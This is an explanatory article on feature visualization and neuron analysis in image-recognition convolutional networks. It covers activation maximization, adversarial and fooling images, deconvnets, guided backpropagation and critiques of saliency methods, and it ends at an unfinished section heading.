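# Feature visualization and neuron analysis in convolutional networks

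## Convolutional networks and the question of what a unit responds to

Feature visualization is a set of methods for producing or selecting images that show what some part of a neural network responds to. The part may be a single unit (one element that outputs a number), a weighted combination of units, or a whole layer. Researchers developed these methods mainly on convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition through the 2010s. They use feature visualization alongside other kinds of neuron analysis, such as matching units to named objects or switching units off to see what the network then gets wrong.

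Convolutional networks need interpreting because training sets their weights, often millions of them, and leaves no description of what any of them is for. Shortly after these networks began to win image-recognition contests, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) argued in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that without a clear idea of how the networks work, building better ones comes down to trial and error.

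Since 2009 researchers have also computed images from scratch to excite a chosen unit, but interpreting these images has remained difficult. With no other constraint, the computed image tends to be high-frequency noise. To make it interpretable, researchers add an image prior, meaning any penalty, constraint or image generator that steers the result toward natural-looking pictures. The resulting image depends on both the network and the prior. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, says that with the strongest priors it can be unclear which parts of the image came from the network and which from the prior.

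### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers. The network outputs one score for each category it can assign.

Filters perform most of the computation between a convolutional network's input and output. A filter is a small block of weights, for example 7 by 7 pixels wide and three colours deep. The network lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant. It then shifts the filter by a fixed number of pixels, the stride, and repeats until the filter has covered the image. The resulting grid of numbers is a feature map, and a filter and its map together make up one channel. Because a channel applies the same weights everywhere, "unit" in this literature usually means the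 whole channel, although one can also examine its value at a single position.

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Some layers are followed by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of a feature map, commonly 3 by 3. Pooling shrinks the grid and discards the exact position of the maximum, so a small shift of the image often changes the output little. Without these operations, a stack of filters would be equivalent to a single large filter.

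The next layer applies its own filters to the feature maps below it. Each unit in that layer therefore depends on a wider region of the original image, called the unit's receptive field, and on more complicated combinations of the earlier filters' outputs.

Most of the networks in this field were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Its yearly competition used 1000 categories and ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among the network's five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton) describes AlexNet, which has eight layers. The averaged predictions of several such networks won in 2012 with an error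 of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers. The averaged predictions of several copies won in 2014 with an error of 6.67%. Both networks are old by the standards of image recognition. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, against roughly 5% for a trained human, and the classification contest ended (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

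Inception V1 is worth examining in detail because many of the later pictures come from it. The grid sizes and channel counts below come from Szegedy and colleagues' description, and the receptive fields are calculated from the filter sizes and strides given there.

| Stage | Grid | Channels | Widest receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 | 3 colours | 1 pixel |
| First convolution (7 × 7 filters) | 112 × 112 | 64 | 7 pixels |
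| Second convolution (3 × 3 filters) | 56 × 56 | 192 | 19 pixels |
| Inception module 3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 59 pixels |
| Inception module 4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 171 pixels |
| Inception module 5b | 7 × 7 | 1024 | whole image |
| Class scores | none | 1000 | whole image |

An Inception module runs filters of three sizes and a pooling path side by side and stacks their outputs. Of the 512 channels in module 4a, for example, 192 come from 1 by 1 filters, 208 from 3 by 3 filters, 48 from 5 by 5 filters and 64 from the pooling path. Distill articles call this module mixed4a. There are nine such modules, and from the fourth onward the receptive field is wider than the image.

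After the last module the network averages each channel over its grid, and a final layer of weights turns the 1024 averages into 1000 class scores, also known as logits. A step called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If S(c) is the score of class c, its probability is

P(c) = exp S(c) / Σ exp S(k),

where the sum runs over all classes k. Suppose a network knows three classes and gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The probability of the top class is 0.67. Lower the other two scores to −1 and −2, and that probability rises to 0.94 although the score of the class itself has not moved. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used raw scores for this reason when they computed pictures of classes: an image can raise a probability merely by making the alternatives unlikely. *Feature Visualization* also reports better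 pictures from raw scores, but leaves open whether this is the reason or whether the softmax is just harder to optimize through.

### Gradients with respect to the weights and to the image

A gradient gives, for each number one could adjust, the rate at which some output would change if that number rose slightly. To train a network, researchers feed it labelled images, measure the error, compute the gradient of the error with respect to the weights, and move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet this way for roughly 90 passes through 1.2 million images.

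To study a trained network, researchers hold the weights fixed and use backpropagation to compute how an output would change with each pixel. Training uses the same algorithm to compute how the network's error would change with each weight.

A 3 by 3 filter whose rows are all −1, 0, +1, with no constant term, can illustrate the input gradient. The filter responds to a vertical edge with the dark side on the left. If 0 is black and 1 is white, an edge patch whose rows are all 0, 0, 1 gives a sum of 3. A flat grey patch, with 0.5 everywhere, gives a sum of 0 because the positive and negative weights cancel. Raising one pixel in the top row by 0.1 and recomputing the sums shows how sensitive each sum is to that pixel, which is what the input gradient measures.

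| Pixel raised by 0.1 | Weight at that pixel | Sum on the edge patch | Sum on the grey patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| top left | −1 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| top centre | 0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| top right | +1 | 3.1 | 0.1 |

On both patches the sum changes by 0.1 times the weight at that pixel. The sum is z = Σ w(i) x(i), with weights w and pixels x, so ∂z/∂x(i) = w(i). The gradient with respect to the patch is therefore the filter itself, whatever the patch contains. (The gradient with respect to the weights is the patch, since ∂z/∂w(i) = x(i).) Among all patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, the one that is a positive multiple of the filter gives the largest sum.

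Displaying a first-layer unit's weights as a small colour picture shows what the unit responds to. Krizhevsky and colleagues did this for the 96 first-layer filters of AlexNet, each 11 by 11 pixels and three colours deep, and found stripes and edges of various orientations and widths, along with coloured blobs. They had split the network across two graphics processors, and in every training run the filters on one processor were largely insensitive to colour while those on the other were mostly colour-specific.

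This approach already fails at the second layer. Second-layer filters in AlexNet are 5 by 5 positions wide and 48 channels deep, and those 48 numbers are weights on the outputs of other filters, so they can't be printed as colours. One can still compute the gradient of a second-layer unit with respect to the pixels, but it now depends on the image. With the edge filter, for example, swapping the dark and bright sides of the edge patch changes the sum to −3. The ReLU turns this into 0, and a slight change to any pixel leaves it at 0, so the gradient after the ReLU is zero, whereas for the original edge it was the filter itself. Max pooling has a similar effect, since it passes the gradient only to the position that held the largest value, and that position varies from image to image.

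Simonyan and colleagues use the gradient of a class score at a given image to approximate the score linearly near that image. A deep unit in effect has a different filter for every image, and none of these filters describes what the unit responds to in general.

### The preferred stimulus

Neuroscientists had faced much the same problem with cells in the brain, without access to the weights. They looked for a cell's preferred stimulus, the input that makes it fire most. In the best-known work, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while projecting shapes of light onto a screen or the retina. At first they used round spots, and the cells did not respond. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts that in 1958, after hours of recording, they slid a black dot into the instrument and the cell, in Hubel's words, "went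 off like a machine gun".

Round shapes were poor stimuli for these cells. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) classed 233 of the 303 cells they studied as simple. A typical simple cell had a long, narrow region where light increased its firing, with regions on either side where light suppressed it, or the reverse arrangement. For cells with an excitatory centre, the best stationary stimulus was a slit of light that just covered the centre. Turning the slit by more than about 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. Diffuse light had almost no effect because the two kinds of region nearly balanced, much as the grey patch above gave a sum of zero. From a map of the regions, Hubel and Wiesel could usually predict, at least qualitatively, how a simple cell would respond to a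 new shape, roughly as one can predict a first-layer filter's response from its printed weights.

The other 70 cells, which they called complex, could not be characterized this way. One did not respond to round spots of any size. After trying many shapes, they found that it responded to a thin horizontal slit, almost regardless of the slit's exact position within the receptive field. No map made with small spots would have predicted this. In later work on monkeys, Hubel and Wiesel (1968) described a "possibly over-simplified" hierarchy in which simple cells feed complex ones, which resembles the layers of a convolutional network.

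The complex cells also expose the main weakness of the idea. A picture of one slit at one height correctly shows what excites such a cell, but it omits the cell's most distinctive property, its tolerance of position. Zeiler and Fergus made this objection to images computed for network units, arguing that an optimal stimulus gives no information about a unit's invariances, the changes to the input that don't affect its response. A unit may also respond to several unrelated stimuli. *Feature Visualization* describes one in Inception V1 that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies, and a picture of any one of these would mislead. An optimal stimulus also doesn't show what the unit does at the moderate activations that ordinary photographs produce. For a cell in a cat's brain, the experimenters may never have tried the best stimulus.

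### Finding images, computing images and removing units

With a network the search can be far more systematic. The simplest method is to run a large set of photographs through it and keep those that activate a unit most strongly. These dataset examples are real and varied images, and researchers can also inspect photographs that activate the unit only moderately. Their drawback is that the same things often appear together in photographs. If the strongest examples for a unit all show dogs on lawns, the unit may respond to the dog, the lawn, or the combination.

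One can instead use activation maximization, which computes an image by following the input gradient step by step until the activation is high. *Feature Visualization* argues that this separates what causes a response from what only occurs alongside the cause, since the procedure adds a lawn only if the lawn raises the activation. Without other constraints, it can also produce patterns that no camera would record, so image priors are used to discourage them.

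Ablation means setting a unit's activation to zero and measuring what the network then does worse. It tests how the rest of the network uses the unit's output, while photographs and computed images show what activates the unit. A unit can respond strongly to dog faces and still make little difference to whether the network recognizes dogs.

Attribution is separate from feature visualization, though early papers sometimes called both "feature visualization". It identifies the parts of a particular image responsible for an activation or a decision. Simonyan and colleagues did both in the same paper, using the same gradient. To visualize a class, they started with a blank image and repeatedly changed its pixels to raise the class score. The resulting image shows the class as the network has learned it, independent of any photograph. To make a saliency map, they computed the gradient of the class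 score once for an actual photograph and marked each pixel by the size of the gradient there.

A saliency map may highlight a dog's head without showing whether the fur, the eyes or the shape of the ears mattered. A feature visualization of a single unit may clearly show fur but not whether that unit contributed to the network's decision about the dog.

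## 2009 to 2015: Computing an image that excites a unit

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximization as a way to picture units beyond the first layer. They treated the task as an optimization problem: of all inputs of a given size, which one gives the chosen unit its highest activation? With the network's weights θ held fixed, they looked for

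x* = arg max h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here x is the image written as a list of pixel values, and h is the weighted sum entering the unit plus the unit's constant. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. Without the norm constraint, the problem often has no solution. For example, if a unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, doubling every pixel doubles the sum, so the sum has no maximum.

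### A unit with two inputs

Suppose an image has two pixels and the unit has weights w = (3, 4) and no constant term, so its activation is 3x₁ + 4x₂. As with the edge filter, the input of a given length that activates the unit most is a positive multiple of the weights. The weights have length 5, so the best input of length 1 is w/5 = (0.6, 0.8), which gives an activation of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

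Gradient ascent finds the same answer step by step. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Each step adds 0.1 times the gradient to the input and then rescales the result to length 1.

| Step | Input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 3.00 |
| 1 | (0.96, 0.29) | 4.04 |
| 2 | (0.88, 0.48) | 4.56 |
| 3 | (0.80, 0.60) | 4.80 |
| Limit | (0.6, 0.8) | 5.00 |

A unit that computes f(x) = max(3x₁ + 4x₂, −4.9x₁) still reaches 5 at (0.6, 0.8), but it has a second local maximum of 4.9 at (−1, 0), where the first pixel has the opposite sign and the second is zero. The unit therefore responds almost equally to two very different inputs. With small steps, half of all starting points on the circle lead to each peak, so a single run finds only one of them.

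Repeating the run helps only if the starting points are varied enough. If both pixels start between 0 and 1, every run ends at (0.6, 0.8), so there wrongly appears to be only one peak. Keeping only the run with the highest activation also hides the other peak, because it discards the run that reached 4.9.

### The first experiments

Erhan and colleagues used a deep belief net, whose layers each learn to model the statistics of the layer below, and a stacked denoising autoencoder, whose layers learn to restore corrupted inputs. Neither network was convolutional. They trained both on 2.5 million distorted versions of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset of 28 by 28 pixel images, and on 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels.

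For each unit, they began with random pixel values between 0 and 1, followed the gradient, and after every step rescaled the image to the average norm of the training examples. They stopped when the activation no longer rose by much. They did this from nine random starts and kept the image with the highest activation.

Some of the images for third-layer units trained on digits looked like pseudo-digits. In networks trained on natural images, second-layer units of the deep belief net gave gratings, and second- and third-layer units of the autoencoder gave corners, among other patterns. Most of the nine starting points led to roughly the same image, with similar maximum activations. Erhan and colleagues found this surprising for such a non-linear function and concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or the units tended to have a single dominant peak. Their starting points may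 also have been too alike to reveal other peaks, as the two-pixel example shows.

They also fed each unit's image back into the network and recorded how strongly the other units responded. The images mostly excited the units they were computed for. This check was useful because an image that excites every unit in a layer would reveal little about any one of them.

With slightly larger patches of 20 by 20 pixels, different starting points no longer led to the same image. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked earlier only because digits and tiny patches are simple, but they expected good results from convolutional networks even on large images.

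### The "cat neuron"

*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011), often called the "cat neuron" study, made the method much better known. The team trained a nine-layer autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on unlabeled 200-by-200-pixel frames, one from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had a billion weights, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. Each unit received input from a small region, as in a convolutional network, but the weights differed from one position to the next.

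To find a face unit, they ran 37,000 test images through the network, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest random ImageNet pictures. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, classified images above the threshold as faces, and recorded the best accuracy. They then picked the unit with the highest accuracy in the network. They repeated the procedure for human bodies and cat faces with separate test sets.

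| Method | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the untrained network | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best unit in the trained network | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 76.7% for bodies and 74.8% for cats. The face unit misclassified almost one test image in five. Choosing the best unit and threshold on the test images inflates the measured accuracy, but the untrained network had the same advantage and did far worse, so selection alone can't explain the face unit's accuracy. When Le and colleagues removed the training images in which a face detector found a face, the best accuracy fell to 72.5%. The unit's selectivity therefore depended on faces in the training data, although the network had never received the label "face".

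Le and colleagues then computed an optimal input of norm 1 for each chosen unit. They took the resulting pictures of a face, a cat's face and a human body as confirmation that the network had learned these concepts. They also looked at the 48 test images that excited the face unit most. Most of the evidence comes from the accuracies. The computed pictures also show that the face unit responds to a face-like pattern produced without a photograph of a face, but Le and colleagues acknowledged that such a search can get stuck at a local optimum.

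### Pictures of whole classes

Simonyan and colleagues brought the method to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and believed they were the first to do so. Because this network had learned from labels, they knew in advance which output unit stood for which class, whereas Le and colleagues had needed labelled test images to find their cat unit. For a class c with score S(c, I) on image I, they looked for

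arg max S(c, I) − λ‖I‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This L2 penalty takes the place of the fixed norm: it lets the image grow only as long as the gain in score outweighs the cost. They had trained the network on images from which they first subtracted the average training image, so they started the ascent at zero and added the average back at the end.

For the two-pixel unit with weights (3, 4), the best input under this penalty is w/(2λ). Setting λ to 2.5 gives (0.6, 0.8) again, and setting it to 0.5 gives (3, 4), the same pattern with five times the contrast. For a linear unit like this one, λ changes only the strength of the pattern, but in a deep network it can also change the pattern itself, because a stronger image may switch different units on. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph turns it into noise but leaves the sum of their squares unchanged, so the photograph and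 the noise get the same L2 penalty.

The class pictures still contained recognizable parts, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, but they did not depict single objects. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that one picture captured several aspects of a class's appearance, and some parts appeared many times across the image. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen (2016) criticized earlier activation maximization for mixing colours, object parts, scales and orientations that belong to different kinds of image.

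### High-frequency patterns

In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) give an example of the noise that unconstrained ascent produces. Starting from a random image, they followed the gradient of the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The final image strongly activated that output and the network classified it as a bell pepper, but people saw only a fine-grained pattern with no pepper in it.

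*Feature Visualization* reports that carefully tuning the step size does not remove such patterns. After a long run, some of what the unit detects in real images tends to appear, but the noise dominates it. The article does not claim to explain the noise fully, but it attributes an important part of it to pooling and to filters that move more than one pixel at a time, both of which leave grid-like patterns in the gradient. In the first layer of Inception V1, for example, 7 by 7 filters move two pixels at a time, so a pixel away from the border lies under 16, 12 or 9 placements of each filter, depending on its row and column. The gradient at a pixel adds up the contributions from these placements, so its typical size varies from one pixel to the next for reasons unrelated to any object. Gradient ascent adds this variation to the image at every step.

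### Adversarial examples

The same kind of optimization, started from a photograph, gave a more troubling result. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign a wrong label of their choice. Dumitru Erhan, the first author of the 2009 report, was one of the co-authors. For an image x and a target label l, they wanted to minimize ‖r‖ such that the network labels x + r as l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they instead minimized

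c|r| + loss(x + r, l),

where the loss is low when the network favours label l and c sets the cost of changing the image. They searched for a value of c at which the label changed.

They succeeded with every image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. They showed a set of photographs that AlexNet classified correctly before the change and as "ostrich" after it. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508, or less than 2 steps on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. They also trained a car classifier on the features of Le and colleagues' network and made it miss cars by altering the images in the same way.

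Random noise caused far fewer errors. On MNIST, one classifier still labelled about half the digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while its accuracy on adversarial examples was zero. Adversarial changes computed for one network also caused errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into halves and trained a small non-convolutional network on each. They computed changes against one network and enlarged them to a standard deviation of 0.1. The other network misclassified 43% of the altered images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

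Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause of adversarial examples is that networks behave too linearly. In a linear system, many tiny changes can add up to a large one. For example, a unit might compute a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting each number by 0.01 in the direction of its weight raises the sum by about 15, whereas shifting each by 0.01 in a random direction typically changes it by about 0.04. Following the gradient can make a very large number of tiny changes add up in this way, and the resulting pattern need not resemble anything.

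This also makes it plausible that adversarial examples and the noise in computed images are related. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) supports this by reporting that high-frequency patterns appear less often in networks that resist adversarial examples.

### Fooling images

Adversarial examples still look like the original photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) asked whether networks would also give confident labels to images that people can't recognize. They tested LeNet, a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, and a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

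Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. It stores the best image found so far for each class, picks one at random, alters it, and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the stored image for any class where it gets a higher confidence (softmax probability).

Nguyen and colleagues represented images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel could change independently, which gave images like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favoured symmetry and repetition. People had already used the indirect encoding to breed recognizable pictures by hand, so Nguyen's team hoped it would produce recognizable objects here too.

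| Training data | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST | indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The images were mostly unrecognizable. Static was much less effective against the ImageNet network, although it reached at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1000 classes. Images made with the indirect encoding had a median confidence of 88.11%, close to the network's median of 86.7% on real photographs that it classifies correctly.

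Gradient ascent on the softmax output produced another kind of fooling image, which the network classified with 99.99% confidence. Adding an L2 penalty, as Simonyan and colleagues had done, made the images more recognizable and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%.

Retraining only partly protected networks against fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues added the images to the training data as an extra class, trained a new network and ran evolution again. On MNIST, evolution still produced new fooling images after fifteen rounds. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence in the evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures made with the indirect encoding into the "fooling" class, so it had at least partly learned to detect the encoding's style.

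### What a computed image can show

Fooling images contain some features of the class they are assigned. The one for "starfish" contained the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Of the images evolved against Inception V1, 20.7% received the same top label from AlexNet, far more than expected by chance with 1000 classes. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation was that a classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, but does not need to learn how probable the image itself is. Features that separate starfish from the other 999 classes are therefore enough for high confidence, even if the image contains no starfish.

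Researchers disagree about how meaningless these images are to people. In eight experiments, Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess the machine's label. They picked it more often than chance would predict, even for images described as totally unrecognizable. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, made easier by the limited choice of answers. With better controls, agreement fell to near chance. Both accounts are consistent with the images containing a few cues to the class but not depicting it.

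This weakened the common interpretation of images computed by activation maximization as "what the network looks for". The optimizer searches among all possible grids of pixels, nearly all of which are unlike any photograph, and training does little to constrain how a unit responds to them. A noisy image that excites a unit does show something true about the network, but it may be a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs.

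A recognizable image can also mislead. Nguyen and colleagues saw the repeated object parts in their images as a sign that networks learn local features rather than the overall structure of objects. They were more cautious in their 2019 survey, because the optimizer could also be responsible for the repetition. When it changes pixels one by one, adding another patch of shiny green skin is easier than assembling a whole pepper. They also warned that an image computed for one unit may excite another even more. An image that maximizes "hartebeest", for instance, is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike.

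*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced new regularizers to improve the poor images, and many other remedies followed. Researchers who prefer the more natural-looking results do so because of how they look, and can't justify the choice by activation. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the unrecognizable images scored 99.99% and the more recognizable ones 98.6%.

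## 2013 to 2014: Projecting activations back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus started with photographs that already excited a unit, rather than searching for an image, and worked backwards through the network to find the pattern of pixels behind each activation. Each photograph gives its own picture, so a set of pictures can show the range of inputs a unit responds to, which a single optimal stimulus can't.

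They worked backwards using a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which has the same filters as the network under study but runs from feature maps to pixels. Zeiler and colleagues had proposed deconvnets in 2011 for learning features without labels, but here the deconvnet is used only as a probe and isn't trained.

### One activation, step by step

The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass, during which "switches" record the position of the largest value in each max-pooling window. One then chooses an activation, sets all others in its layer to zero, and repeats three operations layer by layer down to the pixels.

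The first operation is unpooling. Suppose a pooling window held 1 and 6 in its top row and 0 and 2 in its bottom row. Pooling kept only the 6, so the deconvnet cannot restore the window exactly. If a value of 4 comes back down to this window, the deconvnet places it at the top right, where the 6 was, and puts zeros in the other three positions.

A ReLU then sets any negative values to zero and leaves the 4 unchanged. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that the forward feature maps never contain negative values, so the reconstructed maps shouldn't either.

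Finally, the deconvnet applies the transposed filters, which are the same filters flipped vertically and horizontally. Each value in a map adds a copy of its filter, multiplied by that value, to the layer below, and overlapping copies add up. If the window belongs to a first-layer channel with the edge filter described earlier, the 4 adds a patch with rows of −4, 0, +4 to the picture, forming an edge with its dark side on the left.

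The resulting image resembles a small piece of the photograph, in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out. The image is specific to that photograph because the switches come from it.

### From corners to whole objects

Zeiler and Fergus applied the deconvnet to an eight-layer network, similar to AlexNet, that they had trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. For randomly selected channels, they found the nine strongest activations among the validation photographs, projected each one separately, and printed the projections beside the corresponding photograph patches.

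Channels in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Those in layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text. Layer 4 was more class-specific, with channels for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had channels for whole objects in varied poses, including keyboards and dogs.

For one layer-5 channel, the nine patches appeared to have little in common, but the projections showed the grass behind the objects and left out the objects. The deconvnet thus seemed able to show whether a channel that activates on a picture of a dog on a lawn is responding to the dog or the lawn.

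They also projected the strongest activation of selected channels at several points during training. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the data, but the upper ones developed only after 40 to 50 passes.

### Covering parts of the photograph

In a separate experiment that did not need the deconvnet, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph. For each position of the square, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activation of the layer-5 channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

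In a photograph of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face with the square significantly lowered the probability of "pomeranian". When the face was hidden but a ball in the picture was visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, so the strongest channel was not the best guide to what the decision depended on.

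Placing a grey square over the region that appeared in a channel's projection also sharply reduced that channel's activation. Zeiler and Fergus took this as validation of their other projections. The drop supports the location of the projected pattern, at least in the three photographs they show, but the square is too coarse to check details such as the outline of an eye.

### Changing AlexNet's first layers

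Zeiler and Fergus then used their pictures to look for faults in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very high and very low frequencies (fine detail and broad gradations) but few in between. Projections from the second layer contained aliasing artifacts, which are false patterns caused by sampling an image too coarsely. They attributed these artifacts to the first layer's stride of 4 pixels, so they reduced the stride to 2. They also shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. The table gives validation errors for single networks.

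| Network | First layer | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their replication of AlexNet | 11 × 11 filters, stride 4 | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Their own network | 7 × 7 filters, stride 2 | 38.4% | 16.5% |

The improvement was substantial, and the new second-layer pictures had no visible aliasing. But the comparison can't show which change helped, because filter size and stride changed together. The new network also had denser connections in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet's were sparse because it was split across two processors. The uneven first-layer filters are visible in the printed weights, so only the second-layer aliasing needed a deconvnet to diagnose.

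### Saliency maps and the link to the gradient

Simonyan and colleagues made their saliency maps from a gradient that has three values at each pixel, one per colour. Each map shows the largest absolute value at each pixel. To improve the maps, they averaged the results over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph.

They tested the maps by using them to locate objects. They took the pixels in the top 5% of saliency as examples of the object's colours, and those in the bottom 30% as examples of the background's. A colour-based segmentation method then assigned the remaining pixels to object or background, and they drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object. In the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, this gave a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Their network, unlike the winner's, was trained only on image labels, with no information about where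 the objects were. Their entry the previous year, a different system trained with full annotations, had an error of 50.0%.

Simonyan and colleagues also compared the deconvnet with backpropagation, layer by layer. Both methods apply the transposed filters at a convolutional layer and place the value at the recorded switch at a max-pooling layer. They differ only at the ReLU. Backpropagation passes a value through wherever the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass, whereas the deconvnet passes it through wherever the value coming back is itself positive.

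### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined the two rules in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). They had built an ImageNet network without max pooling, using filters with larger strides to shrink the grid. The network's top-1 error was 41.2%, close to AlexNet's 40.7%. Without pooling there were no switches, so they could run the deconvnet without a photograph.

This worked for the first three layers, but the deconvnet failed to produce sharp, recognizable structure for higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues explained that units in those layers respond to such varied images that no single image represents them, so a useful picture must depend on a particular photograph. Their method, guided backpropagation, uses the photograph at each ReLU, passing a value back only where both the forward input and the backward value are positive.

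Suppose four ReLUs receive the inputs 2, −1, 3 and −2 in the forward pass, and the layer above passes back the values −1, 4, 5 and −3.

| | ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | ReLU 3 | ReLU 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Backward value | −1 | 4 | 5 | −3 |
| Gradient passes | −1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Deconvnet passes | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The −1 at the first ReLU means that raising its output would lower the chosen unit's activation. Of the three methods, only the gradient keeps this information. The second ReLU was off, so the gradient there is zero, but the deconvnet passes the 4 anyway. As Springenberg and colleagues noted, neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient, so their values don't measure how sensitive the activation is to each pixel.

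They compared the three methods by eye. To get switches for the deconvnet, they replaced the strides in their trained network with max pooling. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest pictures, with or without switches. It also gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet on CaffeNet, which was trained with max pooling. They didn't test in either comparison whether sharper pictures give more information about the unit.

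### Choosing a different unit

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, checked this by changing the unit they projected from. If a projection describes a unit, choosing another unit should give a different picture. They ran a photograph through AlexNet and saved the pooling switches and which ReLUs were on. They then projected back from the most active unit in a layer, from another random unit, and from a random positive mixture of all units.

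The pictures barely differed, particularly in the deeper layers. This was true of the deconvnet, the gradient, and a hybrid with the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the recorded information determines most of the picture and that the methods are poor at directly describing individual units. Zeiler and Fergus selected each photograph for its high activation, so it is already representative of the unit. The projection can therefore look specific to the unit even if the backward pass adds little that is specific to it.

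In the deconvnet, the switches are the only information recorded from the photograph. To measure how much information they contain, Mahendran and Vedaldi trained other networks to reconstruct photographs from a network's output together with some of the recorded information. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with the switches alone than with the ReLU record alone, and using both lowered it by another 15%. Sharpness depended most on the ReLU on the way back, which keeps only positive values, then on the record of which ReLUs had been on, and less on the switches. A version of the hybrid without switches arguably gave a crisper picture than the deconvnet with them.

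They also repeated the object-marking test on 4,276 photographs with hand-marked objects. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the area they cover together. With AlexNet, the gradient scored 57.1%, the hybrid 55.6% and the deconvnet 48.3%. A blob that was the same for every photograph scored 46.3%.

Mahendran and Vedaldi could not obtain Zeiler and Fergus's network, and the deconvnet pictures they produced were less sharp than the published ones, so the original projections may have been somewhat better than these tests suggest. They did not extend this criticism to activation maximization. That method starts from noise, so no carefully chosen photograph shapes the result, and the pattern of switches and active ReLUs changes as the image changes.

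### Recovering the photograph from random filters

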